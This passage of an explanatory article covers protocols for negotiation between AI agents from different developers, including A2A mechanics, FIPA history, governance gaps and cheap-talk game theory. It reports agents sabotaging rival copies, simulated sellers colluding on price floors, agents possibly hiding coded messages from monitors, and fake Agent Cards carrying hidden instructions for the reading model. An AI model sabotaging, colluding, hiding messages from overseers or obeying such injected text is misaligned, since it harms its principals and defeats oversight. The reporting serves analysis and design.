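# A standard channel for negotiation between AI agents from different developers

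## What a negotiating channel is and why one is disputed

A negotiating channel lets AI agents bargain with one another. It consists of a protocol, which is a published set of rules for the form and order of messages between programs, and a service that carries those messages. One agent can send another a proposal, and the other can accept it, refuse it or make a counterproposal. Software has traded by fixed rules for decades, on stock exchanges for example. Software that can haggle in ordinary sentences about almost anything, with a counterpart built by another company, is newer. Whether such agents should share one standard channel, and what kind, is an open question. The answer matters for prices, for competition between AI companies and for how much outsiders can see of what the agents do.

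### Agents, principals and developers

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. Most current agents have a large language model at their core. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how they work as a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step using tools such as a web browser, a payment service or a message to another agent, and the model takes in the result and plans again. This loop allows an agent to recover from a refusal. If a seller turns down one price, the agent can try another price or another seller.

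An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed protocol for agents with different principals, adds that the agent is accountable to its principal. The developer is the company that builds the agent or the model it runs on. If someone lets a shopping assistant buy a bicycle, that person is the principal, and the company that built the assistant is the developer.

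An agent's principal and its developer can have different interests. Chan and colleagues point out that an AI company may hesitate to let users limit activities that earn the company money, such as making purchases or viewing advertisements. Principals and developers also don't match one to one. One firm may run agents from several developers, and two people on opposite sides of a sale may use the same product. In that case both agents run on the same model, but each has its own instructions, memory and tools, and serves a different person.

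### Why agents of different developers meet

Businesses need agents from different developers to work together because they buy from more than one supplier. In Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, Rao Surapaneni, a vice president at Google Cloud, says the original hypothesis behind Google's protocol for agents was that customers were deploying agents from several technology providers and that those agents had to work together.

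*Agents* (Choudary, 2026) describes a new class of consumer assistants, including Muse and Instinct, that search and evaluate options for a shopper and could eventually deal directly with sellers' agents. Some personal agents already write to each other. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) reproduces a post by a user who had told their Instinct agent to get a Netflix code from their sister's Instinct agent.

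Bargaining between two agents is still uncommon in business. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found few deliberately connecting agents to one another. Where agents do negotiate, the other side is usually human. Pactum's agents bargain with suppliers for Walmart, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for operators such as DHL, but the suppliers and most of the carriers are people. Reid and colleagues regard putting agents on both sides as a near-term extension of systems that already work. Developers are preparing for this. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees' agents traded books. Anthropic has also asked law firms how an agent should serve its client without disregarding the other party's interests, according to a Financial Times story cited in Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026).

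*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, predicts "high-frequency negotiation" between AI agents, by analogy with high-frequency share trading, because software can negotiate far more often than people can. In its example, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. The assistants bid, one gives way, and the other pays it for the concession.

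In such a meeting, each agent works from its own principal's wishes and the other agent's messages. It cannot inspect the other's model or read its instructions. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) uses this arrangement in its experiments, giving each user private information, such as preferences or constraints, and a private channel to their own agent. The two agents talk over a separate channel that neither user sees, so a principal may know as little about what the agents say to each other as an outsider does.

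### A bicycle for sale

*Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) illustrates the coming practice with two agents discussing the price of a second-hand bicycle. With numbers added, the same example can explain most of the concepts that bargaining requires.

Suppose the seller will take no less than $80 and the buyer will pay no more than $100. These figures are their reservation prices: the worst price each would still accept. A deal is an agreement on terms that both sides accept, here a price *p* somewhere from $80 to $100. The seller then gains *p* − 80, compared with not selling, and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, compared with not buying. The two gains always add up to

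(*p* − 80) + (100 − *p*) = 20.

This total of $20 is the surplus, and the price only determines how the buyer and seller split it. At $85 the seller gets $5 and the buyer $15, and at $99 the seller gets $19 and the buyer $1. If the buyer's limit were $70, there would be no surplus, and the right outcome would be no deal.

Buyer and seller therefore both want the sale to go through but have opposing interests on price, which makes bargaining awkward. A seller's agent that reveals its $80 floor invites an offer of $81, and a buyer's agent that reveals its $100 limit invites a demand for $99. Both agents have reason to hide or exaggerate their limits, but if both exaggerate too much, they can miss a sale that would have suited both sides.

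*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which trade can fail even when both principals have chosen the same fairness rule, because each agent applies the rule to its own estimate of what the product is worth to the buyer. In the bicycle example, suppose both agents know the seller's minimum is $80 and have been told to split the surplus equally. The seller's agent uses data about similar shoppers to estimate that the buyer would pay up to $120, so it computes a fair price of $100. The buyer's agent knows the buyer's true limit is $100, so it computes $90. If neither agent may depart from its rule, there is no sale.

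Most deals also have more than one term, so talking can enlarge the surplus as well as divide it. Suppose delivery would cost the seller $5 in time and petrol and is worth $15 to the buyer. Including it raises the seller's reservation price to $85 and the buyer's to $115, so the surplus grows from $20 to $30. The agents will gain that extra $10 only if one of them brings up delivery.

### Passing on a task and bargaining over one

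Many of the messages agents send each other today delegate a task. The buyer's agent might ask a mapping agent for the route to the seller's house. The request has a clear form, a good answer is easy to recognize, and the mapping agent has no stake in where the buyer goes. If something goes wrong among agents that all serve the buyer, the buyer can step in and decide.

When a buyer and a seller disagree, nobody has the authority to impose a settlement. Qian and colleagues distinguish on this basis between agents that answer to one principal and agents whose principals are independent of each other. When the principals are independent, a dispute can end only by mutual agreement, by a policy that both sides accepted beforehand, or before an arbiter whom both have chosen. Each agent must consider that the other may be misreporting, and each principal needs a record of what happened that does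 not depend on the other side's word.

Current agents are better at delegation than at working with peers. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents worked together efficiently when they could treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggled with peers that had their own goals when there was no clear hierarchy. One experiment had three copies of a model rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. All the models tested mistook the resulting interference for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage their rivals. Runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. The conflict arose from the agents' ordinary tasks, although none of them had been sent to bargain.

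Protocols differ in the same way. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), Google's Agent2Agent focuses on finding an agent that can handle a given task, while a protocol from IBM Research has separate message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering.

### Four questions in one

The question of whether there should be a standard channel contains at least four separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

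**Should there be a common message format?** A shared format lets an agent from one developer find an agent from another, open a connection and parse the messages it receives. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) divides the problem into three layers: whether two agents can connect, whether they use the same message structure, and whether they understand each other's meaning. A format handles the first two, but the third is harder. Two agents may both parse "I could let it go for 90" correctly and still disagree about whether it was an offer.

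**Should the channel have rules for bargaining?** Such rules define what counts as an offer, whose turn it is and when the talks end. They do not require a new message format. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), for example, puts a small rulebook inside ordinary Agent2Agent messages. Under these rules, an agent can make an offer, accept a particular earlier offer, or reject and leave. Turn numbers go up by one, and the deadline is fixed at the start. An agent must give a reason if it proposes terms worse for itself twice in a row. A developer could support the common format but oppose all of these rules.

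One dispute is over who may read the messages. Possible readers include the two principals, the company that runs the service, competitors, a regulator and the public. A channel can have a standard format and still encrypt its contents. Hylak raises the related problem of what one agent may ask another. A roommate's agent should be able to check whether anyone has bought dish soap, but not to ask for the most embarrassing purchase in the order history. Restricting who can read the conversation would not prevent that leak, because the agent asking is a legitimate participant.

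**Should its use be compulsory?** A law could require agents to bargain only over an approved channel, or a marketplace could make this a condition of selling there. Incentives are also possible. Chan and colleagues suggest that websites could encourage agents to use an interface built for them by allowing more requests per minute there than on pages meant for humans. The choice matters most to anyone who wants to monitor bargaining, because a voluntary channel shows only the conversations of those who chose to use it.

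### The main options

Instead of using a common channel, firms can make private arrangements in pairs. A retailer and a supplier, for example, can agree by contract how their agents will exchange offers, what the agents may sign and who pays for mistakes. The terms can fit the business exactly, but if each of *n* firms wants to deal with every other, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 arrangements, which is 45 for ten firms and 4,950 for a hundred. Someone selling a used bicycle will not sign a contract with the developer of each potential buyer's agent, so the buyer's and seller's agents would fall back on email or a marketplace's chat window. Reid and colleagues note that a contract or a platform's terms can govern a link between organizations, but that a link to an agent on the open web may have no governance.

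A common format with no bargaining rules is a smaller step. It lets any two agents connect and haggle however they like, usually in plain language. The seller's agent can praise the bicycle, mention another interested party and hint at a price. The format leaves the agents, their principals and the law to determine whether anything in the exchange is binding.

A common channel with identified parties and recorded offers goes much further. The seller's agent carries a credential that ties it to a real person or company, and "$90, pickup only, valid until Friday" is a separate entry in a log that both sides can produce later. An overseer, meaning a person, program or authority that checks what agents do, could also have access to the log. The name behind an agent need not be public. Chan and colleagues compare identification to the license plate and registry that link a car to its driver, and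 suggest that only authorized parties might see the name, for instance when legal action requires it.

The remaining option is a common channel closed to outsiders. Buyer and seller use the same format as everybody else, perhaps with the same bargaining rules, but only they can read the conversation. Rival sellers and the company that operates the service cannot see the buyer's limit of $100. A competition authority cannot see it either, unless one of the parties hands over its copy of the conversation.

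### The hope and the fear

Supporters hope that agents with a common way of making offers will find more deals that benefit both sides, and with little effort. Businesses could replace one provider's agents with another's without rebuilding every connection, so they would be less locked in to any single AI company. A shared channel would also provide a place to build in safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues argue that these must be in place beforehand because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for people to supervise in real time.

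Some fear that sellers' agents could use a channel that lets them bargain with customers to bargain with each other too, at the customers' expense. Two bicycle shops, for example, could agree to sell nothing for under $95. Anthropic found that simulated sellers agreed on price floors within three rounds over a private back-channel, though they also matched prices with no channel at all. A channel might also help agents avoid oversight, either because outsiders cannot read it or because its readable messages contain hidden ones. Reid and colleagues warn that monitoring can itself push agents towards secret codes when the overseer's constraints conflict with the agents' objectives. Agents could then hide those codes in an orderly public record of offers.

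## How current protocols carry messages between agents

Agent2Agent (A2A) appears to be the most widely backed protocol for messages between agents from different developers. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out how one agent finds another, sends it a request and receives a result. Two agents can negotiate over A2A, but the protocol has no specific message for making an offer.

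### A route request, step by step

Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent wants a route to the seller's house, and another company runs a mapping agent. A2A was designed for this kind of job. The buyer's agent is the client, which starts the exchange, and the mapping agent is the server, which responds.

The client first fetches the server's Agent Card, a small file at a fixed address on the company's website. The card lists the agent's name and skills, the network addresses where it accepts requests, and the ways a client can log in. A client can also get cards from a catalog, but no standard catalog exists, according to the second part of Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026). The card gives only a name, description, tags and examples for each skill, so the client needs either a language model or a table written by its developer to decide whether a "Traffic-Aware Route Optimizer" is what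 the buyer needs.

A card can also be fake. Ghumare describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In one, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. In the other, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions, which the client's model reads. Companies can sign their cards digitally, but A2A does not require it. A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the card since a particular key holder signed it, but the client must still decide whether to trust that key holder.

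Next, the client obtains a credential, such as an access token, by some means outside A2A and attaches it to every request. The server must check the credential each time, and production deployments must encrypt the connection. These checks identify the calling program, but not necessarily the person it is acting for. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, from August 2026, describes how engineers at the cloud data company Eon moved three of their agents behind A2A and found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person making the request. They would still choose A2A again. The gap matters more in negotiation, where a seller may want to know whose money an agent is offering.

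The client can now send a message, which has a unique ID, a label for the sender's role, and one or more parts. Each part contains text, a file, a link, or structured data (labeled fields that a program can read without interpreting a sentence). The message about the route needs only one line of English.

The server can answer immediately with a message of its own, or it can open a task. A task is a record of one piece of work, with an ID, a current state and a history. It usually starts as "submitted" and moves to "working". If the mapping agent needs to know whether the buyer minds toll roads, it changes the state to "input required" and waits. If it needs a credential or a person's approval, it changes the state to "authorization required". The client can then supply the authorization, refuse it, or pass the request up to whoever the client itself works for. A task ends as "completed",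 "failed", "canceled" or "rejected", and the last of these means that the server has declined the job. (There is a ninth state, "unspecified", which is only a placeholder.)

By default, the client's call stays open until the task ends or the server needs something. That suits a request for a route, which takes seconds. For longer jobs, the client can ask for an immediate reply and then check back, keep a separate connection open for updates, or give the server an address to send them to.

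The finished route comes back as an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task. The client never learns how the mapping agent produced it. A2A's designers assumed that each agent would be opaque to the other. The first part of *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the client sees a card, a task ID and a series of states, but not the other agent's model, memory, tools or plans. This lets companies work together without exposing their systems. The opacity causes little trouble with a route, because the buyer can judge the result by looking at it.

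### Haggling over the same connection

Suppose the buyer's agent uses A2A to send the seller's agent the text "Would you take $85 for the bicycle?" The seller's agent opens a task, changes its state to "input required" and attaches the reply "I could do $95." The buyer's agent answers "$90 if you deliver it" on the same task. The seller's agent writes "Fine", marks the task as completed and returns an artifact that records the sale. In the earlier example, delivery raises the seller's reservation price to $85 and the buyer's to $115, so the seller gains $5 and the buyer $25.

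All of this is valid A2A, but the exchange has the same form as one of the specification's examples, in which a client asks an agent to book a flight and the agent asks where from and where to. "Input required" covers both a missing airport and a counteroffer. The software that handles the messages can identify the sender and the task, but it cannot tell that $95 was an offer, whether the $85 offer lapsed when the seller replied, or which price "Fine" refers to. A "completed" task might have ended in a sale or only in an answer to a question about the price. Language models will usually infer these things from the wording. If the two models reach different conclusions, A2A has no rule for deciding between them.

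Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation defines the "rejected" state as the agent's decision not to perform the task, which developers could easily confuse with turning down a price. If the seller's agent used this state to refuse a bid of $85, the task would end, and the buyer's next message on it would produce an error. To raise its bid, the buyer's agent would have to open a new task, which it could link to the old one by using the same conversation label or citing the old task's ID.

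Withdrawing an offer is also awkward. If the buyer's agent finds a better bicycle after offering $90, it can ask the seller's agent to cancel the task. The seller's agent should try to cancel it, but it may be too late. Whether the buyer then owes $90 depends on the law and on what the two sides agreed beforehand, if anything.

The seller's agent also has more control over the record. As the server, it creates the task, sets its state and decides which messages to keep in the history. The buyer's agent, as the client, can miss updates if it loses its connection. The A2A specification warns developers not to treat messages as "a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information" and tells them to return results as artifacts. This makes sense for a request such as planning a route, where the result matters much more than the conversation. In a negotiation, however, the messages carry offers,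 which are critical information. A careful buyer's agent would therefore keep its own log, but if the two logs differed, neither side would have a neutral copy to check them against.

In a negotiation, opacity protects the buyer's limit of $100, which stays inside the buyer's agent unless that agent reveals it. It also protects a bluff. If the seller's agent mentions another buyer at $95, the buyer's agent cannot inspect anything to find out whether that buyer exists.

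### What "negotiate" means in A2A, and what developers can add

The A2A specification uses the word "negotiate", but not about prices. One of the protocol's aims is to let agents "negotiate interaction modalities", which means settling on text, files or structured data. Agents also negotiate which version of the protocol to use, though without haggling. The server publishes an ordered list of the connections it supports, and the client takes the first one it can use. The closest thing to bargaining occurs when a server asks for authorization in the middle of a task. The client may then negotiate over the request, correct it or refuse it.

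Developers can add commercial meaning to A2A messages through extensions, which are published sets of extra fields and rules that a server can list on its Agent Card. For example, AP2, a payments protocol for agents, has an *a2a extension*. The sender puts structured data under an agreed name inside an ordinary A2A message, and software that supports AP2 recognizes the data as an "intent mandate", a record of what the user wants the agent to buy. Software without AP2 handles it only as a block of data. A2A messages carry the bargaining rulebook in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* in much the same way.

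Extensions are a reasonable way to add bargaining, but their default behavior is risky for commerce. If a client requests an extension that the server doesn't support, the server should normally ignore the request and carry on. This does little harm if the extension is for formatting citations. With a bargaining extension, however, one agent might send what it treats as a formal offer, valid until Friday, while the other reads it as ordinary conversation. A client can avoid this by checking the card first. A server can also mark an extension as required, so that clients without it get an error. But a common format was meant to let more agents deal with one another, and each required extension reduces the number that can.

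### Earlier languages with messages for offers

Standard messages for bidding and bargaining are much older than language models. In 1980 the computer scientist Reid G. Smith published the contract net protocol, a method for sharing out work among computers on a network. One machine, the manager, announces a task along with a deadline and the conditions a bidder must meet. Other machines send bids, the manager awards the contract, and the winner reports back when it has finished. In Smith's example, a network of sensors, each bid described a machine's position and equipment. The machines all worked towards the same goal, so none stood to gain from a false bid. In 1993 Tuomas Sandholm adapted the method to parties with their own interests. In his system, delivery dispatch centers traded jobs at prices based on how much each job would add to their costs.

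In the early 1990s, researchers in a US government-funded program developed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). Every KQML message carried a label for what the sender was doing, such as asking, telling or subscribing to updates. The idea came from philosophers of language, who had observed that a person who says "I promise" performs an act as well as describing one. KQML was poorly suited to trade. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque objected in 1995 that it had no labels for promises or other commitments. Research groups also built their own variants, which often couldn't work together.

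The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, defined an agent communication language with 22 message labels, including "call for proposals", "propose", "accept proposal" and "reject proposal". A message could also carry a deadline for the reply. FIPA standardized sequences of messages too, including the contract net and a version of it with several rounds of bids. An agent using this language in 2002 could have marked "$90 for the bicycle" unambiguously as a proposal, which A2A by itself does not allow today.

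FIPA defined its labels in formal logic, in terms of what the sender believes and intends. Suppose a seller *s* proposes to a buyer *b* to sell the bicycle for $90. In simplified form, the seller is informing the buyer that

*b* intends the sale at $90 → *s* intends the sale at $90.

Under the FIPA standard, a seller's agent that sends a proposal is informing the buyer's agent that the seller will want the sale once the buyer wants it on those terms. FIPA's definition of "inform" requires the sender to believe what it tells the other agent, so a seller's agent that sends the proposal without believing this breaks the standard.

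Nobody outside the seller's program can tell whether that has happened. Michael Wooldridge argued in 1998 that testing a program against such a standard would mean deriving its beliefs and intentions from its code, and that nobody had a general way to do this. In the same year, Munindar Singh objected that FIPA's approach assumed agents were sincere, which is unrealistic when their interests conflict. Singh wanted the meaning of a message to depend on public commitments. On that view, an agent that accepts a price of $90 owes $90, whatever it believed when it sent the message.

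This objection is well known among researchers, but cost probably mattered more to businesses. FIPA's labels marked a message as a proposal but didn't specify what was being proposed. Two agents also needed a shared vocabulary for bicycles, prices and delivery, and someone had to write one for each line of business. Few companies even had software that could decide what to offer. Ordinary web interfaces were simpler and good enough for placing an order, so FIPA's language stayed mostly in universities and research projects.

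Language models have solved much of the vocabulary problem, since they can read an ordinary description of a bicycle, but agents' intentions are no easier to check. The label "offer" on a model's message is no better evidence of what the model will do next than a FIPA label was. A bargaining standard for today's agents would therefore do better to follow Singh and define what each message commits the sender's principal to.

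### Other protocols and new proposals

The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) provides a common wrapper for text, images and other data. It leaves agents to interpret the content, so it relies heavily on their models' ability to understand one another. An offer for the bicycle would again be a sentence. Ecma International, which also publishes the standard behind JavaScript, approved NLIP as a standard in December 2025, but this approval is not evidence that companies use it.

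IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) came closer to supporting bargaining, if Kang and Diponegoro's description is right. Their paper, *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, traces ACP's typed messages for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering back to FIPA's language. Ghumare reports that ACP merged into A2A in August 2025, but A2A 1.0 has no equivalent of those four messages.

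The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), a community project, deals mainly with identity and routing. It lets an agent prove its identity without relying on a central registry. ANP also describes a stage in which two agents agree, in natural language, on which protocol to use next. As in A2A, this negotiation is about the form of the conversation.

Several newer proposals do make bargaining their main subject:

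- **A2CN**, short for Agent-to-Agent Commercial Negotiation, targets company purchasing. Tech and Business' *New Protocol Enables AI Agents to Negotiate Commercial Deals Autonomously* lists its four parts: checking an agent's mandate, managing the session, exchanging offers and recording the transaction.
- **A202** covers similar ground. The *A202 MCP Server* documentation describes typed records of an agent's authority and a defined set of states for each two-party session. A session could therefore have a state of its own for an open offer, instead of borrowing "input required".
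- **Concordia** produces a signed transcript of every negotiation. According to the *Concordia Protocol* documentation, agents never have to reveal a reservation price.
- **negotiate.v1** is the simplest. In Pier39's *negotiate.v1* specification, a store publishes one file announcing that it is open to haggling, and a shopper's agent then bargains over one product at a time. The agent uses the same kind of web request that a browser sends to open a page, so even a fairly basic assistant could take part.
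- **AGTP-Commerce** concentrates on the transaction. Hood (2026), in *AGTP-Commerce*, proposes a standard format for the details that two agents exchange, while payment companies move the money.

All five protocols are at an early stage, and there is no good evidence yet that companies trade over any of them. AGTP-Commerce is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards, and it expires on December 30, 2026.

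A2A is much better established, although support for it far exceeds use. Ghumare counts more than 150 supporting organizations. In September, *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* (Dougherty, 2026) reported that usage was still low, even though many popular toolkits for building agents support the protocol, and that the most advanced multi-agent systems still ran on a single machine. In November, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reported that 5 out of 22 AI firms were using it. Constant revision may be one reason for the low usage. Version 1.0 broke software written for version 0.3, and according to Ghumare the JavaScript toolkit took four months to catch up. A company that wants a standard channel for bargaining today can choose between A2A, which is well supported but has no concept of an offer, and several protocols that include offers but have no proven users.

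### Six governance functions and five protocols

Kang and Diponegoro compared protocols more broadly, checking whether they contain what a group of agents would need to make decisions together under rules. They listed six functions, drawn from organizational theory, research on multi-agent systems and corporate governance standards. *Membership* means rules for admitting and removing participants and assigning roles. *Deliberation* is a structured exchange of arguments, with turns and challenges. *Voting* combines the participants' preferences into a decision. *Dissent preservation* keeps minority views in the final record. *Human escalation* sends a decision to a person under defined conditions. *Audit* requires a log that reveals tampering and lets someone reconstruct the decision.

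They then read the specifications of five protocols as they stood in June 2026. The five were A2A, ACP, ANP, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and ERC-8004, a draft proposal for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain. A protocol scored two points for each function its specification fully covered, one for partial coverage and none if the function was absent.

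| Protocol | Membership | Deliberation | Voting | Dissent | Human escalation | Audit | Score (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | 1 |
| A2A | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 1 |
| ACP | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 2 |
| ANP | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 0 |
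| ERC-8004 | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | 2 |

No protocol fully covered any function, and none provided for voting, preserving dissent or escalating to a human. The partial scores were for fairly thin provisions. A2A got its point because developers can list Agent Cards in directories, although it has no procedure for admitting or expelling anyone. ERC-8004 got a point for audit because a blockchain keeps a lasting record of transactions, but that record was not designed for reconstructing decisions.

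Not all of this applies to bargaining. Kang and Diponegoro's main example is a company whose five agents must jointly decide whether a proposed computer system meets compliance requirements. Two agents haggling over a bicycle don't need to vote, and they can walk away if they disagree. ACP's messages for offers and counteroffers earned only partial credit for deliberation because they serve two parties with opposing interests, but a negotiating channel needs messages that do this. The most important columns for a sale are audit, because buyer and seller may later dispute what they agreed, and human escalation, because a principal may want to approve the price.

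A2A's score for human escalation looks too harsh. Its "authorization required" state, which Kang and Diponegoro do not discuss, lets an agent pause a task until someone grants permission. The specification's example is human approval before a destructive action. Ghumare adds that permission granted at one interruption does not automatically cover later messages on the same task, which is sensible for a buyer who has approved $90 but not $95. However, A2A has no rule about when an agent must ask a person. Kang and Diponegoro's definition requires both conditions for escalation and a mechanism, and A2A has only the mechanism, so "partial" would be a fairer score.

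Kang and Diponegoro make clear that the matrix also covers only what the specifications contain. Any of these protocols could carry a vote or an appeal to a manager as ordinary data, and a company could build a well-governed system on top of one. But agents from another company would not know how to interpret those messages without shared definitions. Kang and Diponegoro note that A2A's extensions could supply the definitions, but they found that nobody had proposed a governance extension. They expected the gap to narrow significantly within six to twelve months, most likely through such extensions.

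## What non-binding talk can and cannot achieve

When the seller's agent writes "I could do $95", the message is free to send and does not bind the seller, and the buyer's agent cannot check whether it is true. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Haggling through plain A2A consists almost entirely of cheap talk, including any bluff about another buyer. A common message format without bargaining rules would mostly give agents more opportunity for cheap talk, so its value depends on what cheap talk can achieve.

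Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that a free message can have consequences because the listener acts on it. If a lie would lead the listener into a mistake that also hurts the speaker, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth. They therefore reject the view of some economists that free messages are worthless because a liar can send them as easily as an honest speaker. They also show that talk often fails when the two sides want different things, contrary to others' assumption that parties who can talk will settle on an outcome that is good for both.

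### Agreeing on where to meet

The easiest case is when both sides want the same thing. Farrell and Rabin use the example of two colleagues choosing a restaurant, but their numbers also fit the handover of the bicycle. The buyer and seller have agreed on a price and must now go to the same place. Each gains 3 if they meet at one of three convenient squares, and 1 if they meet at the distant train station. If they go to different places, neither gains anything, and a party who goes to the station loses 2.

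The seller's agent writes "Market Square at noon". The buyer's agent has two reasons to believe it. First, the seller wants the buyer to expect Market Square only if the seller is going there. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-signaling. Second, if the buyer goes to Market Square, the seller's best choice is to go there too, which makes the message self-committing. This one free message is enough for both sides to get their 3.

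Meeting at any of the four places is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Talk can help the two sides pick one of these equilibria, but it doesn't have to. If the buyer's agent ignored every message, the seller's agent would have no reason to write anything meaningful, and ignoring its messages would then be sensible. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Farrell and Rabin think it is implausible among speakers of the same language, who start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it. Agents built on language models share ordinary English, so they meet this condition without any special vocabulary.

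The two sides could also coordinate without talking if everyone in town always met at the station, but they would gain only 1 each. Farrell and Rabin note that conventions are rarely the best choice because nobody designed them for the case at hand. Default terms in a commercial protocol have the same weakness. They prevent misunderstandings, but two agents that can discuss delivery may find better ones.

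Even a mild conflict makes talk less effective. Suppose the buyer and the seller each prefer a handover near their own home. Each gains 2 from meeting at its preferred place, 1 from meeting at the other's, and nothing if they miss each other. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied a similar payoff structure, with firms deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only one. Talk sometimes helped the firms coordinate, but it could not ensure coordination if their interests conflicted at all. Farrell thought the analysis would also apply to bargaining and to choosing compatibility standards.

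The size of the effect is easy to work out for the handover. Without messages, and if neither side has any special claim, each goes to its own preferred place with probability 2/3. They then meet 4/9 of the time, or 44%, and each gains 2/3 on average. Now let both agents announce a place at the same moment, keep to it if they have named the same one, and otherwise guess as before. If each announces its own preferred place with probability *q*, announcing that place is as good as announcing the other's when

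2(1 − *q*) + (2/3)*q* = *q* + (2/3)(1 − *q*),

which gives *q* = 4/5. The announcements match 32% of the time. Adding the lucky guesses after a mismatch, buyer and seller meet 62% of the time. Talk has helped considerably, but more than a third of the handovers still fail.

Farrell and Rabin compare simultaneous announcements to two people on a sidewalk who keep stepping the same way to let each other pass. If only one agent could speak, the two would always meet, but at the speaker's preferred place. Longer conversations also help, because either side can eventually give in. A protocol's rules about turns therefore affect how often agents reach agreement and which side benefits more.

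### Aumann's objection

Many joint projects carry a risk that choosing a meeting place does not. For example, the agents of two delivery companies might be planning the next day when a customer offers a large load that needs trucks from both. If both send a truck, each company earns 9. A company that keeps to its local jobs earns 7, or 8 if the other sends a truck for the load. A company that sends a truck alone earns nothing. The table lists company A's earnings first.

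| | B goes for the load | B stays local |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes for the load** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A stays local** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Games of this kind are called stag hunts, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Both going and both staying are Nash equilibria. Both companies prefer the equilibrium in which both go, but going is risky. If company A expects B to go with probability *q*, then going earns A an average of 9*q*, and staying earns 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*) = 7 + *q*, so going is better only if *q* is above 7/8.

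The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that promises should not reassure either side in a situation like this. The promise "we will send a truck" is self-committing, since a company that expects the other to go will want to go as well. But it isn't self-signaling, because a company that secretly plans to stay local also wants the other to go, which would earn it 8 instead of 7. Honest and dishonest companies would make the same promise, so the listener can't use it to tell which kind it is dealing with.

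Farrell discussed the argument in 1988, before Aumann published it, and thought its strength depends largely on when the speaker decides. If company A has already chosen to stay and then writes its message, Aumann's argument is compelling. If A writes first and decides afterwards, it is less clear that the argument holds, because A may reason that B will believe the message and that going is now the better choice. Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate.

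In experiments with people, non-binding announcements have increased cooperation greatly in some games and much less in others. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester play one of two games, in which both players could announce an intention by computer before choosing. In the first game, the safe choice paid the same whatever the other player did, so a player who meant to play safe had no reason to mislead anyone. Announcements raised the rate of joint cooperation from 2% to 70%. In the second game, as in Aumann's example, a player who chose safety gained if the other tried to cooperate, and so had a reason to mislead them. Announcements raised the rate only from 5.5% to 18.5%. When both players had announced that they would cooperate, they did so in more than 96% of choices in the first game and fewer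 than half in the second.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested students in Barcelona and got a very different result. In one version of the game, which used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, one player in each pair marked an intended move on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both chose. They cooperated 86% of the time, compared with 17% when nobody could send a message. Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing, in a version that paid a lone cooperator slightly more than nothing. Both players cooperated 88% of the time when the sender wrote the message before choosing a move, 38% when the sender chose first, and 13% without messages.

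The payoffs can't explain the gap between the two studies, because Charness reran the second Manchester game in Barcelona and got 84% cooperation. The remaining differences include the number of speakers (one or two), the medium (paper or computer), and the group of students. Aumann's argument is therefore too strong as a prediction about people, but people's willingness to believe a self-serving promise seems to depend on small details of how they communicate. Whoever designs a channel controls some of these details. An agent's instructions from its principal may also fix its move before the conversation begins. Such an agent resembles Charness's early choosers, whose messages were much less effective.

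### Why credible messages become vague

Agents talk not only about what they will do but also about facts that only one side knows, such as the condition of a bicycle. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed how much a listener can learn from a speaker who wants to exaggerate to a limited extent.

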